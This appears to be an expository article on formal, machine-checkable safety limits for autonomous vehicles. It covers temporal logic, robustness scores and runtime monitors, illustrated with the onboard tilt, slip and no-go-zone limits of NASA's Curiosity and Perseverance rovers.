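# Machine-checkable safety limits for autonomous vehicles: no-go zones, slope bounds and wheel-slip caps

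## Writing a safety limit so that a machine can check it

An autonomous vehicle chooses at least some of its own movements without a person steering it. Mars rovers need this ability because a radio message from Earth takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach them. Drones, driverless cars and warehouse robots have it mostly to save money. The people responsible for such a vehicle want to rule out certain behavior. A program can compare a number with a threshold, but it can't use a general instruction to be careful. A machine-checkable safety limit is therefore a condition on quantities that the vehicle can measure or predict, precise enough for a program to decide whether a given drive satisfies it.

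Before a drive, a program can check the planned route or the steering software against such limits and reject whatever breaks them. During the drive, a program called a monitor can compare measurements with a limit and, if necessary, stop the vehicle or hand control to a simpler system. The methods come partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and partly from control engineering.

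### From a sentence to three conditions

Suppose an operator tells a rover to "drive safely to that rock". "To that rock" is easy to make precise as a requirement that the rover come within, say, one metre of the rock's coordinates at some point. "Safely" is harder because it covers several concerns, each of which needs its own measured quantity.

The operator draws a polygon on the map around a field of soft sand to the left of the route and requires the rover's position to stay outside it. This polygon is a no-go zone, which rover teams call a keep-out zone and drone engineers call a geofence. A keep-in zone is the reverse, an area the vehicle must not leave. To keep the rover from rolling over, the operator requires its tilt, the angle between the vehicle's own vertical axis and the direction of gravity, to stay below 30 degrees. To keep the wheels from digging in, the operator requires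 wheel slip to stay below 0.5. Wheel slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that did not become the intended motion. If the wheels turn far enough for one metre and the rover advances 70 centimetres, the slip is 0.3. At a slip of 1, the rover makes no progress. These thresholds are illustrations; NASA's Curiosity rover has its own thresholds and its own onboard formula for slip.

The three conditions do not stop the rover from draining its battery or driving over the outcrop the geologists wanted to photograph. Much of the work of writing limits is turning words into numbers, and *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually concrete account of doing this for a robot that helps people to dress. The team started with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which colleagues had derived from an analysis of what could go wrong. They ended with 117 distinct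 formal ones, because some sentences contained several obligations and others demanded the same behaviour. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within 5 ticks" in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, over about ten hours of discussion, but a checking program will treat 0.9 as exact.

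### States, runs and temporal logic

The state of a vehicle is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment: position, heading, speed, tilt and slip. A run is the record of its states over time, in practice a list of time-stamped values. A policy is a rule, such as a hand-written controller or a trained neural network, that gives the vehicle's next action for each situation it can be in. The planner is the person or program that chooses the route or the sequence of actions.

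An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. The polygon, the tilt limit and the slip limit are invariants, but reaching the rock is not, because it has to happen only once. A rover that never moves will usually satisfy every invariant, so a specification made only of invariants would accept it.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" and, in the versions that engineers use for vehicles, time windows in seconds. The operator's instruction now reads:

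*always (position outside polygon) and always (tilt < 30) and always (slip < 0.5) and within 3,600 seconds (distance to rock < 1)*

*Safety Verification and Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles based on Signal Temporal Logic* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2022) uses the same pattern for a simplified car, which must always stay outside the obstacle and must be inside the goal region at some time within a given window. Operators can also be nested. For example, "always (if slip ≥ 0.5, then within 10 seconds speed = 0)" allows slip to reach 0.5 or more but requires the vehicle to stop within 10 seconds when it does.

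Few engineers write such formulas directly. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts a restricted English and translates it into temporal logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for a rover that inspects hot spots on a grid map. One of the 28 requirements is "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". The word "always" matters because FRET fills in "eventually" when the writer leaves the timing out. "Rover shall satisfy tilt < 30" would then hold for a rover that started level and overturned an hour later.

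Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a game of capture-the-flag on a grid, together with a temporal-logic specification for one team. They asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, which meant avoiding the opponents and bringing the flag home. There were three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent; the participants averaged 45 percent. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident, and rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees showed no clear benefit. More worrying, participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. A tool will apply a misunderstood property blindly, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out, so a limit that a machine can check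 may still be the wrong one.

### Robustness: by how much a run keeps a limit

If the limit is 30 degrees, a rover that peaked at 12 degrees and one that peaked at 29.9 degrees get the same yes-or-no verdict. Robustness is a number that also measures the margin. It is positive if a run satisfies the formula, negative if the run breaks it, and larger in magnitude the further the run is from the limit.

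If a vehicle records tilts of 12, 18 and 26 degrees during a run and the limit is 30, the margins are 18, 12 and 4 degrees. The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin, here 4 degrees, because every reading must be within the limit. A fourth reading of 33 would lower it to −3. The robustness of "eventually" is the largest margin, because one reading within the limit is enough. "And" takes the smaller value of its two parts, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A program can score a formula of any length by applying these rules from the innermost part outwards. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a score of exactly zero does not show whether the formula holds.

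*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for calculating robustness, compares two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run keeps the limit with a robustness of +0.048, a narrow pass, and the other breaks it with −0.198. Robotics benchmarks usually report only the share of runs that completed the task. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) object in *SPECOLA* that this hides the margin of success and any requirement the robot broke during the run. Their tool attaches robustness monitors to nine simulation environments and benchmarks.

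The score can also be misleading when it combines margins in different units. Suppose the run above also had slip readings, expressed as fractions, of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against the limit of 0.5. The slip margin is 0.2 and the tilt margin is 4 degrees, so the rule for "and" returns 0.2, which suggests that slip came closer to its limit. Dividing each margin by its own limit reverses the order, giving 0.13 for tilt and 0.4 for slip. Somebody has to choose that scaling, and that choice determines which danger the combined score reflects.

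A rule of the form "if this happens, then react" can also pass without the reaction being tested. Slip never reached 0.5 in this run, so the run satisfies "if slip ≥ 0.5, then stop within 10 seconds" even though the rover never stopped. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant a request within five time units. A run with no requests scores +1 under the ordinary rules. Their alternative measure, which scores only the system's response, returns plus infinity and so marks the pass as empty. A hundred test drives on firm ground would satisfy the slip rule without triggering it, so they would give no evidence about the brakes.

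### The true quantity and its measurement

A program checks the measured tilt against the limit, but the danger comes from the true tilt. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that if a run satisfies a formula with robustness ε, every other run that stays within a distance smaller than ε of it at every moment satisfies the same formula. For example, if the limit is 30 degrees and the highest reading is 26, the robustness is 4 degrees. If the sensor is never more than 2 degrees wrong, the true tilt was below 30 at the moments of measurement. If the sensor can be 5 degrees wrong, the true tilt could have been 31, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stayed within the limit.

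The limit must also hold between readings. Fainekos and Pappas show that sampled readings can be enough to check a claim about continuous time if there is a bound on how much the quantity can change between samples. Suppose the rover reads its tilt every ten seconds, and the terrain and its speed cannot change the tilt faster than one degree per second. Between the readings of 18 and 26 degrees, the tilt could have risen for nine seconds to 27 and then fallen for one. With a sensor error of up to 2 degrees, the worst case is 29, just inside the limit. If the tilt could change at two degrees per second, it could have reached 32 between those two readings, so even a perfect sensor could not confirm that the rover stayed within the limit.

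Estimates of position and slip can also be wrong. If a rover's position estimate has drifted by three metres, the rover can be in the sand while its map shows it outside the no-go zone. Engineers usually allow for this by enlarging the zone by the largest position error they expect, which works only if the actual error is no larger. Wheel rotation alone cannot reveal slip, so rovers use visual odometry, which compares camera images from before and after a step to measure how far the rover actually moved.

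### Why a limit on the present state is not enough

A vehicle can satisfy the limit "position outside polygon", with positive robustness, even when it can no longer avoid entering the no-go zone. For example, a vehicle one centimetre outside the zone and heading straight for it at five metres per second will be inside in two thousandths of a second, and braking cannot prevent this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

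They distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that meets the limits now. The safe set is the subset from which the vehicle, under a given policy, will keep meeting the limits forever. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts inside it stays inside. The car by the wall is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because it cannot stop in the remaining distance. Its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed.

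The safe set depends on the policy as well as on the machine. A state that is safe under a policy that brakes early may be unsafe under one that brakes late, so a position or speed can be called "safe" only with respect to a named policy. Engineers can also ask for the largest safe set that any permissible policy could maintain. A family of methods called reachability analysis computes this set by working backwards from the states that break the limit. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state.

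Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks to approximate the safety value fast enough for a moving robot. The network predicts a non-negative correction, which the program subtracts from the plain distance to the nearest obstacle to get the safety value. However badly the network errs, it cannot mark a point inside a known obstacle as safe. The guarantee is only partial, because the network can still underestimate how much room a fast robot needs.

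The other common approach is to leave the main controller unchanged and add a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects that the main one is about to break a limit. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the backup, however complicated the main controller is. In one version, the system checks before each action whether a backup trajectory could still bring the vehicle to a safe set of states afterwards, and blocks the action if none exists.

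### Hard limits and chance constraints

Every limit so far has been a hard limit, which a single violation in a single run breaks. Hard limits cannot always be guaranteed. Loose rock may shift under a wheel, and if the possible disturbance has no firm bound, no policy that moves the vehicle can guarantee a tilt below 30 degrees. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation, for example "the probability that tilt reaches 30 degrees during this drive is at most 0.01".

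The dressing robot has both kinds of limit. It must stop moving immediately, without exceptions, when it loses track of the user. It must detect a possible collision with the user with a probability of at least 0.9, presumably because no camera system detects everything. That allows up to one miss in ten, which may be an accurate description of the sensor but would be a poor safety case if nothing else protected the person.

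One recorded run can show that a vehicle violated a hard limit, but it can neither confirm nor refute a chance constraint, which is a claim about many runs or about a model that assigns probabilities to them. The period a chance constraint covers also matters, because a violation probability of 0.001 per step gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one violation over a thousand independent steps.

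### Four ways to check

*Mathematical proof* covers the most cases. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the robot's decisions and physical motion in one model and proves that no run of the model breaks the limit. The proof keeps quantities such as maximum speed and braking power as symbols, so it holds for all their values and covers infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do. It also allows for sensor error, provided the error is bounded. The proof does not show that the model matches the actual robot.

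In *model checking*, the engineer describes the system as a finite number of states, and a program checks every state the system can reach for violations. A grid map of 100 by 100 cells, with four headings and ten battery levels, has 400,000 states, which is easy to check. Adding ten levels of slip makes it four million, and each further quantity multiplies the count, so the engineer has to round values and leave some things out. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues applied the method to the decision-making program of a simulated Curiosity rover that patrolled between four waypoints. They verified, among other properties, that whenever the program orders a move to waypoint A, it will eventually hold the belief (an entry in its memory) that it is patrolling A. This property concerns what the software records, so a rover stuck in sand with a faulty position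 estimate could satisfy it.

*Simulation* runs the real control software, or something close to it, in an artificial world with far more physical detail than a model checker can handle. It is good at finding failures, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define as any violation of the specification and describe as its typical use in safety validation, but it cannot show that none remain. If 300 independent simulated drives produce no violation, the probability of a violation per drive is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but this applies to real drives only if the simulated terrain resembles the real terrain. Commercial aviation uses a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for failures it classes as extremely improbable, and showing this in the same way would take about three billion hours without a failure. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification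 of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots.

*Monitoring* checks the real run and needs no model of the terrain, but its result applies only to that run. Cardoso and colleagues placed a monitor between the decision program of their simulated rover and its wheels. The monitor intercepted any command to turn at a speed above 10 or drive straight at a speed above 15. They chose these limits from tests and call them arbitrary.

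The same written limit can serve several of these checks. Farrell and colleagues wrote 20 requirements in FRET for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. They used them both for proofs about the algorithm and for monitors, which ran in simulation and on the physical test bed. FRET can't automatically translate requirements into the languages of theorem provers, so they did this by hand. A mistake in the translation would leave the proof and the monitor checking different requirements.

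A live monitor also has to work with an incomplete record. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem. Sensor error aside, one tilt reading of 33 degrees shows that a vehicle has broken the limit "always below 30", but nothing can confirm that it has kept the limit until the drive is over. The result for "stop within 10 seconds" may be unknown for the full ten seconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library handles deadlines by delaying the verdict until the window has closed. That works for a test report but is too late for a vehicle at the edge of a slope. A monitor meant to prevent a violation has to predict it. In May 2016, an American F-16 dived towards the Arizona desert with its student pilot unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues recount how its automatic system computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled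 the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

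## Curiosity's onboard limits on tilt, slip and forbidden zones

In spring 2009 Spirit, one of two NASA rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004, broke through a thin crust into loose sand at a place called Troy. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, spent two weeks trying to drive it out, but the slipping wheels dug deeper. JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009) reported that by early May the five working wheels had sunk about halfway into the ground. The sixth had failed three years earlier. Another wheel failed while Spirit was stuck at Troy, according to Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit*, and the following January NASA (2010) declared the rover a stationary research platform.

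A rover that starts to slip in sand should therefore stop early, and it has to do so on its own because the team on Earth learns how a drive went only after it is over. Curiosity, a much larger rover that landed in August 2012, has onboard limits on tilt, slip and position for this purpose. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, 2021) describes how those limits work and lists the drives they stopped up to August 2019, when the rover had covered 21.3 kilometres.

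Human planners at JPL write the commands for each of Curiosity's drives and set the limits for it. While the rover moves, a monitor called fault protection checks the rover's state against those limits eight times a second. If a value is out of bounds, the rover stops. Later drive commands fail without turning the wheels until the team clears the error, which usually takes a day or two.

Stopping is a good enough response because Curiosity is slow. Its wheels cover at most 4.2 centimetres per second, and every drive motor has a mechanical brake that locks when the motor is idle. The rover can therefore nearly always stop in time, unless the ground gives way and it slides.

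### Tilt

Curiosity can tilt up to 45 degrees without toppling, but its nominal tilt limit is 30 degrees. Planners set a lower limit for most drives. They simulate the drive on a 3D terrain model built from the rover's images, then set the limit slightly above the largest tilt in the simulation.

For the drive on sol 472 (sols are Martian days, numbered from the landing), the simulation predicted a tilt of at most 8 degrees, and the planners set the limit at 12. On an uphill stretch the rover reached 12.3 degrees and stopped after four readings in a row above the limit. Four readings take half a second, in which the rover moves about two centimetres. The software checks tilt with accelerometers, which give noisier readings than gyroscopes because a wheel dropping off a small rock disturbs them, but their errors do not build up over time. Requiring several readings presumably keeps a single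 jolt from ending a drive.

At 12.3 degrees the rover was far from tipping over. The stop meant that the drive no longer matched the simulation, either because the rover had drifted off its route or because the terrain model was wrong. A lowered limit like this tests a prediction, while the nominal 30-degree limit protects the rover from toppling. Curiosity never reached the nominal limit in the seven years; its highest tilt was 25.3 degrees, on sol 2477.

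The planners set limits for the suspension in the same way. Curiosity's wheels hang from hinged arms, and the angles at the hinges change when a wheel climbs a rock. Every drive has a minimum and a maximum for these angles. The usual maximum for one of the joints is 17 degrees, and the planners raise it if the route requires a larger angle in simulation.

### Slip and visual odometry

Tilt does not reliably predict slip. In *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) describe a drive on which Spirit reached 100 percent slip on a 16-degree slope but only 20 percent on a 19-degree slope a few metres further on, though the team could see no difference in the ground. Slip therefore has to be measured, and on Curiosity only visual odometry measures it precisely enough.

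In the mode that the planners use most, the rover drives about one metre, stops and takes a pair of stereo images. The software matches dozens of terrain features with the same features in the previous pair. Imaging and processing take 47 seconds on average, about twice as long as driving the metre. On sol 571 the team had the parked rover measure its own movement this way 141 times over an hour and a half, and the average error was 1.5 millimetres.

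The software then computes slip from the positions of all six wheels:

*wheel slip = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆) / (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₆)*

Here *L* is the distance a wheel has rolled since the last measurement, and *d* is the distance between where the wheel is and where it would be if nothing had slipped. Suppose all six wheels roll one metre straight ahead and the rover advances 60 centimetres. Each wheel is 40 centimetres from its ideal position, so the slip is 2.4 / 6 = 0.4. If the rover advances the full metre but also slides 40 centimetres sideways down a slope, the slip is still 0.4. The formula therefore measures displacement in any direction as well as lost progress. It also works for turns on the spot, when the centre of the rover is not supposed to move. Slip can exceed 1 if the rover slides backwards while its wheels turn forwards, as Spirit did on sandy soil.

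Over very short moves, small errors would produce large slip ratios, so the software computes slip only when the path since the last measurement is longer than a set minimum, normally 35 centimetres.

Two thresholds apply. With the usual settings, the rover stops at once if a single measurement exceeds 0.6, and it stops if two measurements in a row exceed 0.4. In temporal logic, with "next" meaning the following measurement, the rule is:

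*always (slip ≤ 0.6) and always not (slip > 0.4 and next slip > 0.4)*

For example, the rover might measure slip of 0.25, 0.45, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47. None of these values exceeds 0.6. The second exceeds 0.4, but the third does not, so the count restarts. The fourth and fifth both exceed 0.4, so the rover stops. The run's robustness is −0.04, a narrow violation. If all the slip was backwards, the wheels have rolled five metres and the rover has advanced about three.

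The rule lets the rover get through a brief period of high slip, but it can also miss sustained slip. Slip measurements that alternated between 0.59 and 0.39 would never break the rule, although the rover would be losing almost half of its wheel travel.

Biesiadecki and colleagues report that the Spirit and Opportunity team first tried a slip limit of 40 percent, found it too sensitive, and raised it until the rovers stopped only when they were making almost no progress. With the higher limit, Spirit stopped late on its sol 454, after measuring more than 90 percent slip. By then its wheels had dug in by nearly their own radius, and several rocks were about to fall into them. Curiosity's rule keeps the sensitive threshold but waits for a second measurement before acting on it. There was little need for the rule on the fairly level ground of the first 200 sols, where slip averaged about 4 percent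 with a single peak of 19 percent, according to Maimone in *Curiouser and Curiouser*.

### Zones

The planners draw no-go zones and keep-in zones on a flat map, as circles, rectangles or triangles. The zones mark dangers that the rover's obstacle detection cannot recognise, such as sand, as well as corridors that the planners consider safe. JPL built a machine-learning system to help classify the terrain, but the planners have mostly drawn the zones by hand, using images and advice from a specialist in surface properties.

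The software checks each step before the rover takes it. If the step would lead into a forbidden area, the command fails and the wheels do not turn. Some driving modes then look for a way around the no-go zone, and others end the drive. The guarantee, as Rankin and colleagues word it, is that the rover "will never choose to enter" a forbidden area.

The check applies to the movement that the software is about to command, starting from the rover's estimated position, so it can't prevent the rover from sliding over a boundary during a step.

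Slip led to boundary faults on two drives. On sol 324, Curiosity was driving backwards through a narrow keep-in zone and drifted towards one side. After 18 metres, the software calculated that the next step would take part of a 2.5-metre circle around the rover across the boundary, and it ended the drive with the rover still inside the zone, as intended. The sol 163 fault is less clear. Rankin and colleagues describe it in one place as an attempt to cross a keep-in boundary because of slip, and in another as an entry into a no-go zone that the planners had expected might end the drive.

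Curiosity is about 3 metres long and 2.7 metres wide, so its corners are roughly 2 metres from its centre, and the circle used on sol 324 left about half a metre to spare. A one-metre step with a slip of 0.6 can put the rover 60 centimetres from where it should be, which in the worst direction would be enough to push a corner over the line before the next measurement.

The slip limit and the zones therefore depend on each other. The more slip planners allow, the more uncertain the rover's position can become during a step, so they consider the limit when deciding how close to an obstacle a route may pass. If they raise it, they should also widen the margin around the zones. The uncertainty can still exceed what they planned for, because the software calculates a step's slip only after the step ends.

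### Seven years of stops

The team attempted 738 drives in the seven years, and 622 reached their goal. Fault protection prevented or stopped the other 116, 53 of them for reasons unrelated to the rover's movement. The most common of these reasons were that the drive ran out of its allotted time (26 cases, usually planned) and that the robotic arm was not in its travelling position (14 cases).

The remaining 63 were mobility faults, of 16 kinds. The planners had foreseen only three of them. The limits on suspension, slip, tilt and zones account for 29:

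| Limit | What the software uses | When it checks | Usual setting | Drives stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension angles | Angle sensors in the joints | 8 times a second | 17 and 7 degrees for the two kinds of joint, adjusted for each drive | 13 |
| Wheel slip | Visual odometry | After each step of about a metre | 0.6 once, or 0.4 twice running | 11 |
| Tilt | Accelerometers | 8 times a second | 30 degrees, usually lowered | 3 |
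| Zones | Estimated position | Before each step | Drawn for each drive | 2 |

The rest include seven drives on which the software found no safe path, six stalled steering motors, five drives with too many visual odometry failures and four on which the rover turned too far from its planned heading.

An earlier conference version of the study, *Driving Curiosity* by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, gives 3 tilt faults in its tables but 7 in its text. The journal version gives 3 and lists the sols (151, 309 and 472), so 3 is very probably right.

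Despite the stops, Curiosity covered 91.7 percent of the distance planners had predicted for these drives. Rankin and colleagues consider the 8.3 percent shortfall acceptable for the sake of protecting the rover. It is harder to tell how much harm the stops prevented. Curiosity neither tipped over nor got permanently stuck, but a stop doesn't show that the rover would otherwise have come to harm, and cautious route planning also helped. By the usual statistical rule, 738 drives without a permanent embedding put the risk below about 0.4 percent per drive, with 95 percent confidence. That calculation assumes the drives are independent and equally risky, but the risk on bedrock differs from the risk in dunes.

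The stops also do not reveal dangers for which nobody had written a limit. Around sol 490, after only 4.6 kilometres of driving, the team discovered wheel damage that threatened the mission. Small, sharp rocks embedded in the ground had been puncturing the thin aluminium. A drive could stay within its limits on tilt, slip and position while the rocks damaged the wheels. The team responded by choosing gentler terrain and later by installing software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as it climbs a rock.

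### A limit that people can change every day

Around July 2014, on sol 709, Curiosity drove into Hidden Valley, a stretch of rippled sand. For this part of the drive, the planners had raised the limit for a single slip measurement to 90 percent. Slip grew from 45 to 77.5 percent over seven steps. The usual settings would have stopped the rover at the second step, because two measurements in a row were above 40 percent. With the raised limits, it continued until a different check, which compares the distance commanded with the distance gained, ended the drive. Engineers had designed that check to keep the rover from driving back and forth in front of obstacles, and the planners had left it on.

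The team tried again on the next sol, with a slip limit of 70 percent for five measurements in a row. The drive ended when the rover exceeded that limit. It had covered 7.78 metres of a commanded distance of more than 17.35, a loss of about 55 percent. Pictures from underneath showed the wheels had sunk about 9 centimetres into the sand.

Something similar happened four years later, on sol 2086, when Curiosity stopped on a rocky slope at 64.8 percent slip. It had a steep rock under one rear wheel and a ridge in front of a front wheel, and it was tilted 18 degrees uphill. The planners raised the limit for a single measurement to 90 percent and sent the rover forward again. On the next drive, slip reached 98.7 percent, the highest of the seven years, and the rover made no progress. Two sols later it backed up one metre and got past by another route.

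The last of these figures, a slip of 98.7 percent, exceeds both the old limit of 60 percent and the new limit of 90 percent. The rover would have had to stop at that measurement under either limit, so the higher one is not to blame. The monitor still caught slip above 90 percent. The relaxed limits had a larger effect in Hidden Valley, where they let the rover continue through several steps that the usual rule would have prevented.

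The software keeps slip within the values that planners set for each drive, so reporting that Curiosity stayed within its slip limit on a given day means little without stating the limit. The tilt limit is easier to interpret. When planners change it from 30 degrees, they usually lower it, and the angle at which the rover could topple doesn't depend on the setting. Slip has no comparable threshold at which damage begins. The danger in sand is sinking, which Curiosity has no sensor to measure, so people estimate it from photographs of the wheels. A slip of 70 percent may be tolerable for two steps on firm gravel but disastrous for ten steps in a dune. This is a good reason to let people who have seen the terrain choose the limit. Perseverance's team also relaxed limits during a difficult climb in 2024.

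But the record of stops gives a one-sided view of how well the planners choose limits. On sol 1689, a drive ended early because the planners had not set the heading limits properly. The rover lost some distance, and the team found out about the mistake. If the planners had instead set a limit too loosely, the drive would have continued, and the mistake would not appear among the 116 cases unless something went wrong.

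The team can also turn off the rover's response to a fault. By sol 1305, electrical shorts in the rover's power source had prevented five drives from starting. Four sols later the team changed the setting for the drive and steering motors to "ignore", and such shorts have not prevented a drive since. The shorts were unrelated to terrain, but they show that the same monitor can detect a condition without responding to it.

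### What happens between two slip measurements

At full speed, Curiosity takes about 24 seconds to drive a metre. In that time the software checks the tilt about 190 times but doesn't check the slip. This hardly matters when the rover measures slip at every step, since the wheels can't dig very far in a metre. It matters more when planners want to cover ground quickly and measure slip less often, because the pictures needed for each measurement take up most of the time.

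In one of Curiosity's driving modes, visual odometry is off and the rover measures no slip, so the slip limit has nothing to check. About 12 percent of its driving over the seven years was done without visual odometry. In a second mode, the rover checks its slip once every 20 metres, over a 40-centimetre step. If it bogs down just after a check, its wheels can keep turning for almost 20 metres of commanded driving before the next one. The team chose this distance by asking how deep they were willing to bury the wheels. They had in mind Opportunity, which dug itself in during some 45 metres of commanded driving in 2005 and needed more than five weeks to get out. Each check also measures only its own short step, so any position error from the previous 20 metres remains uncorrected, and the forbidden zones are enforced only as reliably as the rover can estimate its position from wheel turns.

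A third mode uses faster signals to decide when to measure slip. The rover starts measuring it at every step if its tilt, turning rate, last slip measurement or average motor current exceeds a threshold. Wheels that are digging in draw more current. On sol 672, Curiosity was driving backwards when its wheels began to sink. The rise in current triggered a slip measurement, and the drive stopped. The team freed the rover in a single sol.

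A change in heading can also reveal slip quickly. On sol 1789 the rover's right wheels were in sand and its left wheels were on firmer ground, so it turned as it drove and stopped when it was 30 degrees off its planned heading. Slip on that drive reached 78.3 percent. The heading check runs continuously, so it can catch this kind of slip in the middle of a step, but it would miss equal slip on all wheels.

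One drawback is that the program that steers around obstacles doesn't account for the heading limits. On sol 683 it made a sensible turn to avoid an obstacle, but the turn broke one of the limits and ended the drive.

Up to August 2019, visual odometry found a solution in 20,588 of 20,682 attempts, or 99.55 percent. Most of the failures occurred because the software could not find enough features to track, which often happens on plain sand, where the rover most needs to know its slip. Planners can limit the number of failures they will accept in one drive. On sol 2434 they expected little slip and saw no hazards near the route, so they allowed ten. The eleventh stopped the rover less than three metres short of its predicted distance, and the highest slip it had measured on the way was 13.5 percent. The missing measurements probably hid nothing serious on that drive, but ten steps without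 a measurement would be much riskier on a sandy slope next to a no-go zone.

After the wheel damage, the sinking on sol 672 and the trouble in Hidden Valley, the team came to prefer measuring slip at every step, although this slows driving.

### The climb of 2023 and after

The hardest test of these limits came between May and July 2023, on a 23-degree slope with loose sand and rocks the size of the rover's wheels. Curiosity struggled through half a dozen drives there. "We were basically playing fault bingo," route planner Dane Schoelen recalls in JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Faces Its Toughest Climb Yet on Mars* (2023). The wheels sometimes slipped too much, or a rock lifted one of them too high.

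On 1 June the two problems came together. According to a NASA caption reprinted by Cosmos Observatory, the rover slipped in the sand and veered off its route, and its right middle wheel climbed a long rock that the planners had meant to avoid. Slip caused the problem, but the suspension limit ended the drive, which is a good argument for overlapping limits. Getting the rover up the hill still required people, who found a place about 150 metres away where the slope levelled out. The detour was expected to add a few weeks, and orbital images could not show in advance whether boulders blocked the way.

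JPL says that Curiosity was never in danger during the climb, and the repeated stops are consistent with that. The rover has kept driving since. Silverman reports in *Stargazing* (2026) that it had covered more than 23 miles (37 kilometres) by early August 2026. On 26 August it reached a point one kilometre higher than where it started, according to NASA's *Curiosity Reaches 1-Kilometer Elevation Gain* (2026).

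## Perseverance's path checks and its climb out of Jezero Crater

Curiosity's tilt and slip limits take effect only after a measurement has crossed them. Perseverance has similar limits, but it has also chosen most of its own route since landing in Jezero Crater in February 2021, so it must assess ground before driving onto it. People at JPL give the rover a series of waypoints, along with no-go zones drawn on images from orbit. On two drives in December 2025, generative AI produced the waypoints (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Onboard software called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav, finds a path between waypoints, looking up to 15 metres ahead (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*).

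### The worst position for every wheel

Before the rover follows a path, a program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) examines positions about 25 centimetres apart along it. Predicting exactly how the rover would sit at each position means simulating how six wheels on hinged arms settle onto uneven ground. That takes many rounds of calculation, too many for the rover's slow, radiation-hardened processor. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, describe how ACE calculates bounds on the answer instead:

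1. It draws a box on the height map around each wheel, large enough to contain the wheel at any suspension angle and any tilt the rover could have there.
2. It finds the lowest and the highest ground in each box.
3. It puts these heights into the equations of the suspension. Each side has three wheels, and each wheel can be at its lowest or its highest, which makes eight combinations. Raising a wheel always moves a given joint in the same direction, so the extreme joint angles occur among those eight. From them ACE derives bounds on tilt and on the clearance under the belly.
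4. It rejects the position if the worst value of clearance, tilt or any suspension angle breaks its limit, or if the height range in a wheel's box is so large that the wheel could drop too far.

A simplified rover shows the arithmetic. Its belly is a flat plate one metre square, 60 centimetres above level ground. The main suspension pivots on its left and right sides are two metres apart. Each pivot is one metre behind the front wheel and one metre ahead of the joint that carries the middle and rear wheels. A rock 20 centimetres high lies in the left front wheel's box, and the other five boxes are flat. A second rock, 32 centimetres high, lies under the belly.

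The left front wheel can end up anywhere from 0 to 20 centimetres above the ground. At 20, the left pivot rises 10 centimetres while the right one stays put, so the body rolls by arcsin(10/200), or 2.9 degrees. The left arm pitches up by arcsin(20/200), or 5.7 degrees. The body takes the average of the two sides and pitches by half of that, again 2.9 degrees. The combined tilt follows from the formula

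*tilt = arccos(cos roll × cos pitch)*

and comes to about 4.1 degrees at worst.

To estimate clearance, ACE combines the lowest possible body height with the greatest possible roll and pitch. The body is lowest, at 60 centimetres, when the wheel is on the ground. Roll and pitch can each lower one corner of the belly by 2.5 centimetres, and the second rock is 32 centimetres tall, so ACE calculates a clearance of 60 − 5 − 32 = 23 centimetres. This combination cannot occur, because the body tilts only if the wheel climbs the first rock, which also raises the centre of the body by up to 5 centimetres. The lowest corner stays about 28 centimetres above the second rock wherever the wheel ends up. ACE would therefore reject this safe position if the clearance limit were 25 centimetres, but accept it if the limit were 20.

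The method is conservative, meaning that its errors make the rover look less safe than it is. For example, it measures clearance from the lowest corner of the belly to the highest ground under it, even when the two are at opposite ends. Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms because one missed collision could end the mission and nobody can repair a rover on Mars. The guarantee holds only if the boxes contain the wheels and the height map is right.

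### What the caution costs

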